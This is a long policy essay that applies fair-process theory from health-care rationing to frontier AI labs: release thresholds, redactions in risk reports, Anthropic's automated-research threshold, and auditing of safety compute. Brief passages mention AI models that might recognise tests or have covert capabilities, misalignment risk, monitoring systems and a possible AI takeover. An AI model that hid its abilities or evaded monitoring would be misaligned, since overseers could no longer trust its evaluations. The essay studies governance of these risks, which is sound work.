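Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments. Treatment A gives one patient 10 QALYs. Treatment B gives 1,000 patients 0.02 QALYs each, or about a week of full health. B produces 20 QALYs, so cost-effectiveness analysis favours B. Full acceptability favours A, because the patient who needs A has a far stronger claim than any single patient who needs B. That would still be true if B gave a million patients the same small benefit. Anyone who thought Oregon was wrong to rank tooth caps above appendectomies will find this answer attractive.

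If B instead gave each of the 1,000 patients 8 QALYs, it would produce 8,000 QALYs in total, yet the patient who needs A would still win every comparison, by 10 to 8. Hardly anyone would accept that result. Badano anticipates the problem and cites Alex Voorhoeve's argument that weaker claims may be added up if they are strong enough to be relevant beside the strongest one. Presumably a claim to 8 QALYs would qualify, but not a claim to 0.02. Somebody would still have to decide whether a claim to 2 QALYs qualifies, probably by relying on intuition, which Badano had hoped to limit.

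Full acceptability also leaves open how to compare claims that involve risk. Imagine a vaccine that would protect a million people, each of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying without it, and that costs as much as saving one patient who will otherwise certainly die. Before anyone falls ill, the patient's claim is much stronger than anyone else's. But without the vaccine about ten of the million will die, and each of them will lose as much as the patient would. Decision-makers who compare people's chances in advance will therefore save the patient, while those who compare the eventual losses will buy the vaccine. Any organisation that used full acceptability would have to choose between these methods, including a lab whose model exposed very many people to a very small risk. Badano offered the condition only as a direction worth exploring, so these gaps don't refute it, but they mean it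 isn't ready to replace the relevance condition.

People can also apply this kind of test and reach opposite conclusions. In *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources*, Badano (2014) sought to minimise the strongest complaint anyone might have, and concluded that only four of the commonly proposed values pass: priority to the worst off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost. He rejected personal responsibility for one's health, but *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* finds some grounds for holding people responsible using a similar test, of what the people adversely affected "cannot reasonably reject". Badano's list also leaves out giving everyone a fair chance of treatment, although how much weight to give fair chances is one of the disputes that led Daniels to turn to procedure.

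The tradition behind the full acceptability test is unsettled. T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of the idea that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) wrote that his two particular contributions to thinking about justifiability "may well have been mistakes". One of them was the specific moral theory he had built on justifiability. His doubts don't show that full acceptability is wrong, but a health service would be unwise to make it the only test. It would work better as a check, with committees stating who loses most under each option and what they would say to that person.

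Badano's other criticism is that a committee with many criteria and no rule for weighing them is open to hidden pressure. It has to rely on intuition, which nobody can inspect, so powerful groups can influence the weights without being detected. Badano's example is Herceptin, the brand name of the drug that Rogers wanted. In 2005 early trials suggested that it helped patients with early-stage breast cancer, but the European regulator had not yet received the information it needed to assess the drug's safety for that use. Newspapers campaigned for it, and a patient group marched on Downing Street. The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said that she wanted to see it in widespread use and met staff from a local authority that had insisted on waiting for a licence. The authority then reversed its decision.

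Badano accepts that publicity helps, because no authority would have published "the minister wanted it" as its reason. But an authority could have said that the hopes of patients with early-stage cancer outweighed the missing safety data, and nobody could have shown that it didn't believe this. Daniels's best protection, the accumulating record of decisions, can expose a pattern over several years but does little about a single decision made under pressure, so the objection largely stands.

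### When relevant reasons have unequal effects

Heinrichs raised a problem that would remain even if everybody agreed on the relevant reasons. An American policy for allocating donated kidneys aimed to produce as many quality-adjusted life years as possible per organ. A transplant tends to last longer when the donor's and recipient's tissue match closely, so the policy favoured close matches. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although the policy never mentioned race and fair-minded people would agree that race should not affect access.

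A later policy gave less weight to tissue matching, which improved access for people of colour but reduced the average health gain from each kidney. Heinrichs points out that the new policy also makes access depend indirectly on ethnic background, because its effect on different groups is the reason for preferring it. Choosing between the two policies means deciding how much total health to give up for more equal access, and people can't do that sensibly without measuring both effects.

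Heinrichs therefore proposed that the relevance condition also require organisations to measure the effects of their policies. The condition's original wording already mentions evidence, the appeals condition requires organisations to revise policies when new evidence appears, and Daniels and Sabin ruled out discrimination. But these safeguards help only after somebody has collected the evidence. The kidney policy could have passed a review of its stated reasons, and a patient who waited too long could not have known that tissue matching had affected a whole group.

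Software can repeat this kind of error and can also help reveal it. Heinrichs discusses work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future needs from their past health costs. Among patients with the same past costs, people of colour were significantly sicker. When the researchers used health status instead of cost, many more people of colour qualified. The audit also measured an inequality that probably nobody would have quantified otherwise.

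Heinrichs acknowledges that measurement has limits. It can show that a rule affects groups differently, but not whether the difference is unjust, and the people who chose what to measure may have overlooked the groups that matter. Even so, this objection is the easiest to act on. An organisation has to estimate in advance who will lose under a rule, check afterwards, and publish both results, which it can do without anyone settling a philosophical dispute.

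### Later versions of the framework

Most attempts to repair the framework change who takes part. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005), in *Priority setting in hospitals*, warned that differences in power can seriously impede fair decisions in hierarchical organisations. They proposed adding a condition, empowerment, which *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services* connects with training and orientation that enable people to contribute. The argument for it is that people who have long been looked down on may lack the confidence to speak even when they have a seat on a committee. The hospital staff in Tanzania who feared that their bosses would recognise their handwriting would have needed protection as well as training.

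Mshana and colleagues changed the relevance condition. In their wording, reasons must be ones that stakeholders can agree are relevant, and only participation by the full range of stakeholders can ensure that all the relevant reasons come up. This version avoids having to define a fair-minded person, and an evaluator can check who took part. But stakeholders needn't be fair-minded. A drug company is a stakeholder, and if everyone present must agree, it can veto any reason that counts against its product.

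Rob Baltussen and colleagues developed evidence-informed deliberative processes, a more practical version for agencies that assess treatments. A committee that includes stakeholders settles its criteria in advance, gathers evidence on each, deliberates, and then publishes its reasons and allows appeals. Fixing the criteria early makes it harder to invent one later to justify a favoured drug. In 2023 the World Bank's report *Open and Inclusive* extended the idea of a fair process to health financing, including how governments raise the money. Its criteria include accurate information, participation and inclusiveness, as well as requirements much like Daniels and Sabin's.

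These changes address much of what Rid and Friedman said about public involvement, and they make it more likely that somebody will raise an overlooked reason. But they give a committee no guidance on how to weigh the reasons, and a more diverse committee may well disagree more.

Charlton and DiStefano's proposal deals with the weights more directly. They suggest checking whether an organisation's values, principles, working rules and individual judgements fit together, and treating persistent conflict as a warning. For example, if a committee says that severity matters equally in every disease but repeatedly accepts worse value for money from cancer drugs, it must either defend the difference or change its practice. This offers a way to apply Rid's demand for consistency, and it would make it easier to detect the influence of a campaign like the one for Herceptin. Charlton and DiStefano accept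 that an organisation can be coherent and still act immorally. They would trust coherent judgements more if impartial people with varied experience had made them, and less if those people had a stake in the result.

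## How would a lab set a deployment threshold and publish its reasons?

A deployment threshold settles part of the weighing of criteria in advance. Badano worried that committees with many criteria and no rule for weighing them would give way to pressure, and a lab with a finished model and waiting customers faces a lot of it. If the lab has already written down what it would count as too dangerous, outsiders can at least see whether it keeps to it.

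To set a threshold, a lab first describes a route to severe harm, such as a few people with ordinary biology training making a pathogen. It then works out which model abilities would make that route possible, chooses tests to detect them, and decides which safeguards it will need by the time a model passes those tests. Experts can do most of this, but somebody also has to decide how likely and how large a harm must be before the lab holds a model back, and they can't determine that from test results.

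### What three labs have committed to

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds.

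Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most elaborate of the three policies considered here. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's page on 2 December. It contains four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The third covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

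Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences at Anthropic. As GovAI explains, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has kept two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what the whole industry ought to do. Under the industry list for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the model, that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

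Anthropic's list for itself is shorter. The company will run ambitious security research projects (already launched by April 2026), keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards, and publish risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. Crossing this threshold therefore mainly obliges Anthropic to investigate and explain, although it can still choose to pause.

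Anthropic's explanations are fairly full. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report in which it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, states whether it has crossed a threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk. It may redact passages to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, but the list of grounds is explicitly open-ended. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

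Competitors affect Anthropic's decisions in three situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with models that capable has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that is no harder to copy, Anthropic will try to catch up but need not delay. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a close race is probably the normal situation.

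The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by METR, sets two risk levels. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model is rated Critical if it presents an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its test results and its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

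Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It sets separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the case for safety before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The framework is weaker on publicity, because its main commitment is to share information with governments, subject to confidentiality, when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar.

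All three companies can take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI is the easiest to hold to its wording because it has to announce when it has lowered its standard, while Anthropic has the strongest duty to give reasons.

### Which reasons would a bystander accept?

Anthropic promises to explain why a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, but it does not specify which benefits count, as the relevance condition would require. None of these companies applies accountability for reasonableness to its releases, so what follows extends the framework. The extension relies on the all-affected principle, under which a lab owes reasons to the people it affects, even if they were never its customers.

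A lab's decision to release a model can affect people who have never used a chatbot, such as a nurse in a small Peruvian town whose hospital runs old software. She and her patients would suffer if the model helped criminals break into the hospital's systems. Which of the lab's reasons for releasing the model could she accept as relevant, even if she disagreed with the decision?

The nurse would accept an estimate of the harm, so long as it covers people like her. She needs to know the absolute risk, and Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. But labs usually describe this risk in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Outsiders cannot tell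 from these words whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, or how high Anthropic would let it go.

A lab worried that numbers would give a false impression of precision could publish a wide range and state which end it used. The argument behind a verbal rating is also worth publishing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, for example if its models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A critic can attack one of the eight claims without disputing the whole rating.

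A safeguard is a reason for release only if it is working, so a lab that cites one should say how it checks that the safeguard is switched on, and for whom. Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for contractors' chats with the models from May 2025 to April 2026.

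Whether benefits to users can justify a risk to other people depends on the benefit. The nurse has little reason to accept a risk to her hospital so that programmers elsewhere can finish work sooner. She has much more reason to accept it if the model will also find security holes in her hospital's software and somebody will fix them, or if it speeds up research on diseases her patients have. The lab should compare releasing now with releasing later, since it rarely plans to withhold a model forever. If three more months of work would greatly reduce the danger, only the benefit that people would lose in those three months counts in favour of immediate release. That benefit could be a great many lives if the model would speed up a cure, but it is quite small for a better coding assistant.

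Revenue fails the test when a lab offers it as a reason in itself, because the nurse does not share in the lab's profits. A lab might argue instead that revenue pays for safety research that protects everyone. The nurse could accept that argument, as a patient could accept that a stronger drug industry eventually produces better drugs. But the lab would have to say how much of the money will go to safety research and what would happen to that research if the release came a few months later, because otherwise the argument would justify any profitable release.

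National advantage is harder to judge. One of Amodei's reasons against a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The nurse could share the fear behind this, since she might well prefer that no government, elected or not, gain unchecked power over the rest. But she has no similar reason to want the United States in particular to stay ahead, and a Chinese nurse may want the opposite. Anthropic's own policy also counts against a simple appeal to national advantage, because it lists "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" among the dangers of automated research. Such a disruption would not be simply a benefit just because one's own country caused it.

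A lab could make the reason acceptable abroad by stating the harm it wants to prevent and showing that this release would help prevent it. The second step is difficult because a public release also lets foreign competitors study and imitate the model. Concern about authoritarian states may therefore be a better reason for tight security than for an early release.

### The claim that a rival will release anyway

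Anthropic gives the most careful version of this argument in its policy. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company pauses while others go ahead, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

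The nurse should take this argument seriously. She cares about the total risk to her hospital, so it matters if one lab's restraint would not reduce that risk. But the argument holds only if a rival is close to releasing something comparable, with safeguards no better than the lab's own, and is unlikely to hold back if the lab does. The lab has an interest in believing all of this, and because companies guard their plans closely, it will often be guessing about whether it is true.

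Releasing a second model also adds risk, even when a similar one is already out. Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of enabling a major attack within a year, and that these chances are independent. Releasing the second model raises the total risk from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. The increase is much smaller if the same criminals would use either model in the same way. A lab that cites a rival's release to justify its own therefore needs to explain how far the two models' dangers overlap.

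The comparison can also drift if each lab measures against the most recent release. If five labs in turn each release a model 10 percent more dangerous than the last and argue that the increase is small, the fifth model is about 61 percent more dangerous than the one they started from (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), though nobody approved an increase of that size. One protection is to measure from a fixed date. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the help a model gives to the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A lab loses most of this protection if it uses a fixed baseline to decide whether it has crossed a threshold but a moving one to decide whether to go ahead.

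The argument is most defensible as a conditional offer. A lab can announce that it will hold back a certain kind of model for as long as its competitors do, and say what evidence it would accept that they are doing so. Daniels and Sabin's fair-minded people would look for terms of this kind. Anthropic's promise to match competitors who have contained the risk is a cautious offer of this kind, since it takes effect only if all of them can show they have contained it. Without such an offer, a bystander could accept the rival's conduct as evidence of how much difference a release will make, but not as a reason to raise the level of risk the lab considers tolerable.

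When Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, it has to publish how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. These requirements are good, but they would be better if Anthropic also had to say what would change its mind, such as a rival's decision to delay.

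### What a lab may keep back

Labs have a legitimate reason to keep a fact secret if it would help attackers or is commercially valuable. They may also be tempted to hide facts that would merely embarrass them. The publicity condition calls for treating these three kinds of fact differently.

| Kind of information | What the lab could publish | What it could show to cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
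| Facts that would help attackers, such as a working exploit or a way round a filter | The type of ability, the test, the success rate and the safeguards the lab chose in response | The full results, on secure premises, with the means to rerun the tests |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods or the computing power behind a model | The conclusion, its range of uncertainty, and how far it depends on the secret | The underlying data, under a duty of confidentiality |
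| Embarrassing facts, such as a failed safeguard, a missed warning or a split among staff | Everything except the names of individuals | The evidence needed to confirm that the published account is complete |

Reviewers need the means to rerun the tests for the same reason that Eisai needed a working copy of NICE's economic model.

One document can contain all three kinds. An account of how a filter failed might embarrass the lab and also show attackers where to look. The lab can then disclose the failure at once and explain how the filter was beaten after repairing it. A useful test is whether the lab would have published the fact if it had been flattering. Companies advertise high scores on coding tests, so they can hardly call a similar score a trade secret when it suggests danger.

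Anthropic has published unflattering facts about itself, including the eleven months of missing filters it disclosed in its August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted initially doubting the value of these reports, and credited the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The policy helps by requiring Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. However, readers of the published version cannot know what a company left out, and Mowshowitz's praise was conditional on Anthropic not having silently omitted the worst.

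Trade secrets cause more trouble than the other two kinds, because Anthropic may redact them even when they are important to its assessment of risk. Its remedy is to have outside reviewers read an almost unredacted version and report publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they conceal anything material to a disagreement. The policy requires a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, it requires one only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version cannot judge whether they agree. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust can declare that redactions are that extensive. If none of them did, the employees who see the full report, of whom there are at least 200, could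 object.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to cross the fourth threshold, a decision that tested most of these rules.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to progress, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, they would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

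That is a much higher bar than making researchers twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why. Researchers improve algorithms, but part of overall progress comes from extra computing power. Algorithmic progress might therefore have to run two to three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so running it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra's final guess was about ten times the labour, though this was very uncertain.

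Anthropic revised the definition twice in the months before it had to apply it. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress level. It gave a relevant reason, which was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and level progress is weaker evidence of that. But the July change took effect only a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the models covered in the next risk report. A lab that redefines a limit while approaching it should expect suspicion, and could reduce it by publishing what it would have concluded under the old wording.

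Anthropic had argued earlier, in its February risk report, that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic published its August report on the 14th. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two, and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

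The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

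METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, then published two documents on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

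The second document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. Anthropic could therefore have admitted in August that its models might have crossed the threshold without admitting that they were dangerous.

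Readers could not check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But she had to trust METR's view that AI was the main cause, because Anthropic had redacted the reasons for that view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although most people would next want to know whether anything will slow the acceleration. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions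 but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and thought Congress should ask for the full report.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Nine days later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy, along with criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

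The policy allowed Anthropic to rely on expectation, which is sensible for an early warning. But if the company had relied on observations, people would have asked when the threshold crossing happened and whether the August report was wrong. Relying on expectation let it announce the crossing without conceding METR's point about the July models. It also made the announcement in a document for investors, who are a small part of the population that bears the risk.

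Under the publicity condition, the redacted evidence is the more defensible part. Information that helps other developers automate their research could make the whole field more dangerous, so the Peruvian nurse has a reason to want it kept secret. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Redactions on this scale were not routine. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic made no redactions, though it could have redacted any passage or vetoed publication. This is consistent with the company's explanation that the details of its research were the sensitive matter, but doesn't prove it.

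The omission of the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two is much harder to excuse. The sentence contains no method that a rival could copy, and in November Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two. Perhaps somebody cut the qualification by accident while shortening the text, but readers in August still received a firmer conclusion than the company held on the question that determined whether it had crossed its threshold. A lab that took the publicity condition seriously would allow evidence to be removed from the public version but require that version to state the same degree of confidence as the private one.

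### What a reasoned record could look like

The record below shows a fictional lab, Lindmoor, deciding whether to release a model that is good at breaking into computers. The model and all the figures are also made up. Readers may think the lab's limit on risk is too high or too low, and they can say so because the limit is a number rather than an adjective such as "acceptable".

**Lindmoor 3: release decision of 30 June**

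1. Decision: From 21 July, Lindmoor will give 120 vetted organisations that defend computer systems access to the model. It will not release the model to the public before 20 October. The committee also considered immediate public release and keeping the model internal.
2. Threshold: Before training began, Lindmoor decided to restrict any model that could break into more than 2 of its 40 well-defended test networks without human help. Lindmoor 3 broke into 7.
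3. Estimated harm: The harm in question is an attack that uses the model and cuts off hospital care, power or water for at least 100,000 people for a week. For the first year, the committee puts the chance at 0.2 to 2 percent after a public release with filters, 0.05 to 0.4 percent after a vetted release, and 0.01 to 0.1 percent if the model stays internal. These are total risks from this model, whatever other companies release.
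4. Limit: Lindmoor accepts at most 0.5 percent and judges each option by the top of its range, because the evidence is weak. Public release fails and vetted release passes.
5. Who bears the risk: Mostly people who depend on older computer systems, many of them in countries where Lindmoor sells nothing.
6. Benefits: In a six-week trial, defenders used the model to find and repair 212 serious flaws, 19 of them in hospital software. Vetted release keeps most of this benefit. Other customers will wait about three months longer for a better coding assistant, which the committee considered a small loss.
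7. Reasons not counted: Lindmoor's expected revenue and the country's lead in AI. The committee did not see the sales forecast.
8. Rivals: At least one competitor will probably release a similar model within four months. The committee did not raise its limit for this reason, but it did give more weight to helping defenders early. If that competitor announces a delay, the committee will reconsider within two weeks.
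9. Earlier cases: In March the committee approved the public release of Lindmoor 2, for which the top of the range was 0.3 percent. The limit has not changed since then.
10. Dissent: The vote was seven to two. The minority would have kept the model internal, because one stolen account could be enough for a major attack. The majority replied that the estimate already includes theft, and that repairing hospital software now is worth the remaining risk.
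11. Information withheld: The methods of attack and the names of the test networks, to protect public safety, and details of training, as trade secrets. Two independent reviewers saw all of it and reran a quarter of the tests. One of them thought that the top of the range for vetted release should be 0.6 percent when Lindmoor planned to admit 300 organisations. Lindmoor cut the number to 120, and the reviewer then accepted 0.4.
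12. Failures: A configuration error left the model's filters off for nine days during testing in May. Nobody outside the company had access. Lindmoor now checks the filters every hour.
13. Objections and review: Anyone may object until 14 July, and the committee will publish its answers before access opens. It will decide again on 20 October, or immediately if someone steals an account or a reviewer reports that the risk has passed the limit.

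## How would a lab justify its share of computing power for safety?

### What labs have disclosed and promised

Labs have published much less about how they divide their computing power than about when they release models. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In August, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of that work, according to Constantin's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI promised not to bill customers for the extra cost.

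Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI uses three times as much compute for safety as Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research and development took 70 percent of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would take about 4 percent of the total. OpenAI's figure is the extra compute that monitoring requires, as a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work. If that work uses 10 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 2 units, and if it uses 50, monitoring adds 10. Outsiders can't calculate monitoring's share of the total without knowing how much work the system covers.

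Monitoring and safety research also serve different purposes. Monitoring helps staff catch a model that misbehaves today, and the protection ends when the lab switches the monitor off. Safety research is supposed to produce knowledge that makes later models less dangerous too. A lab could expand its monitoring while cutting its research, or the reverse. Anthropic's estimate covers only a single week, and one large training run could change the share a good deal. Anthropic warned in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated to slow down.

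The best-known promise about safety compute dates from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Because the promise covered only compute the company already had secured, the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If a lab had secured 100 units when it made such a promise and used 1,000 units over the next four years, it could keep the promise with 20 units, or 2 percent of what it used.

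In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use the compute, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so outsiders could not say at any point that OpenAI had fallen behind.

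In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as the economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A third is over five times Anthropic's share in the July week, though "ethical use" may include work that Anthropic didn't count.

### What counts as safety work

Comparisons of how much computing power labs devote to safety depend on what each lab counts as safety. Suppose a lab trains a model to admit when it has failed to finish a task. The model becomes less likely to deceive the people supervising it, and customers find it more useful. A lab that counts all such training as safety will report a much larger share than one that counts none of it, even if both do the same work.

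Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition of capabilities activities that a law or voluntary agreement could use to slow AI development. They wanted restrictions on these activities to slow progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to avoid the restrictions, and they wanted reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

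The simplest definition that meets these requirements counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield preferred a narrower one, partly because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and partly because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. Their definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggested dropping one or both exemptions if the definition was too hard to apply. They also thought it much better to count harmless work as capabilities work than to miss real capabilities work, and they were willing to ignore activities that use very little compute.

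Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts work that serves both safety and capabilities as capability research, has the same bias. The bias makes sense for a limit on capability research, since one large mislabelled project could defeat the limit. It works less well for judging whether a lab does enough for safety. A lab that wanted to report a high safety share would have a reason to drop a project that improves both, even if that project was the best way to reduce risk.

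A lab could report work that serves both safety and capabilities on a separate line. If 4 percent of its compute went to work that only improves safety and 7 percent to work that serves both purposes, readers would know the safety share was between 4 and 11 percent. Someone checking whether the lab had kept to a limit on capability research would use the lower figure, while someone asking whether it neglects safety would want both.

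### How an auditor would check the figures

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has designed a scheme for checking such figures, called verified compute allocation disclosures. In Dean and Larsen's version, a company first logs everything that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job records the job's owner, the type of chips used and for how many hours, the code and datasets, and the AI agent that started the job, if one did. Since some chips are much faster than others, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.

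Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen's illustration shows a company before and after it moves compute out of capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
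| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research, including customer traffic reused in training | 66% | 20% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposers roughly estimated that capping capabilities compute at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They thought a year was probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they had little confidence in any single detail of the proposal.

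The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not classed as capabilities work, with projects that use more compute more likely to be drawn. If mislabelled projects used 10 percent of the compute classed this way, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one. If they used only 1 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which could be difficult if the company had worded the description carefully.

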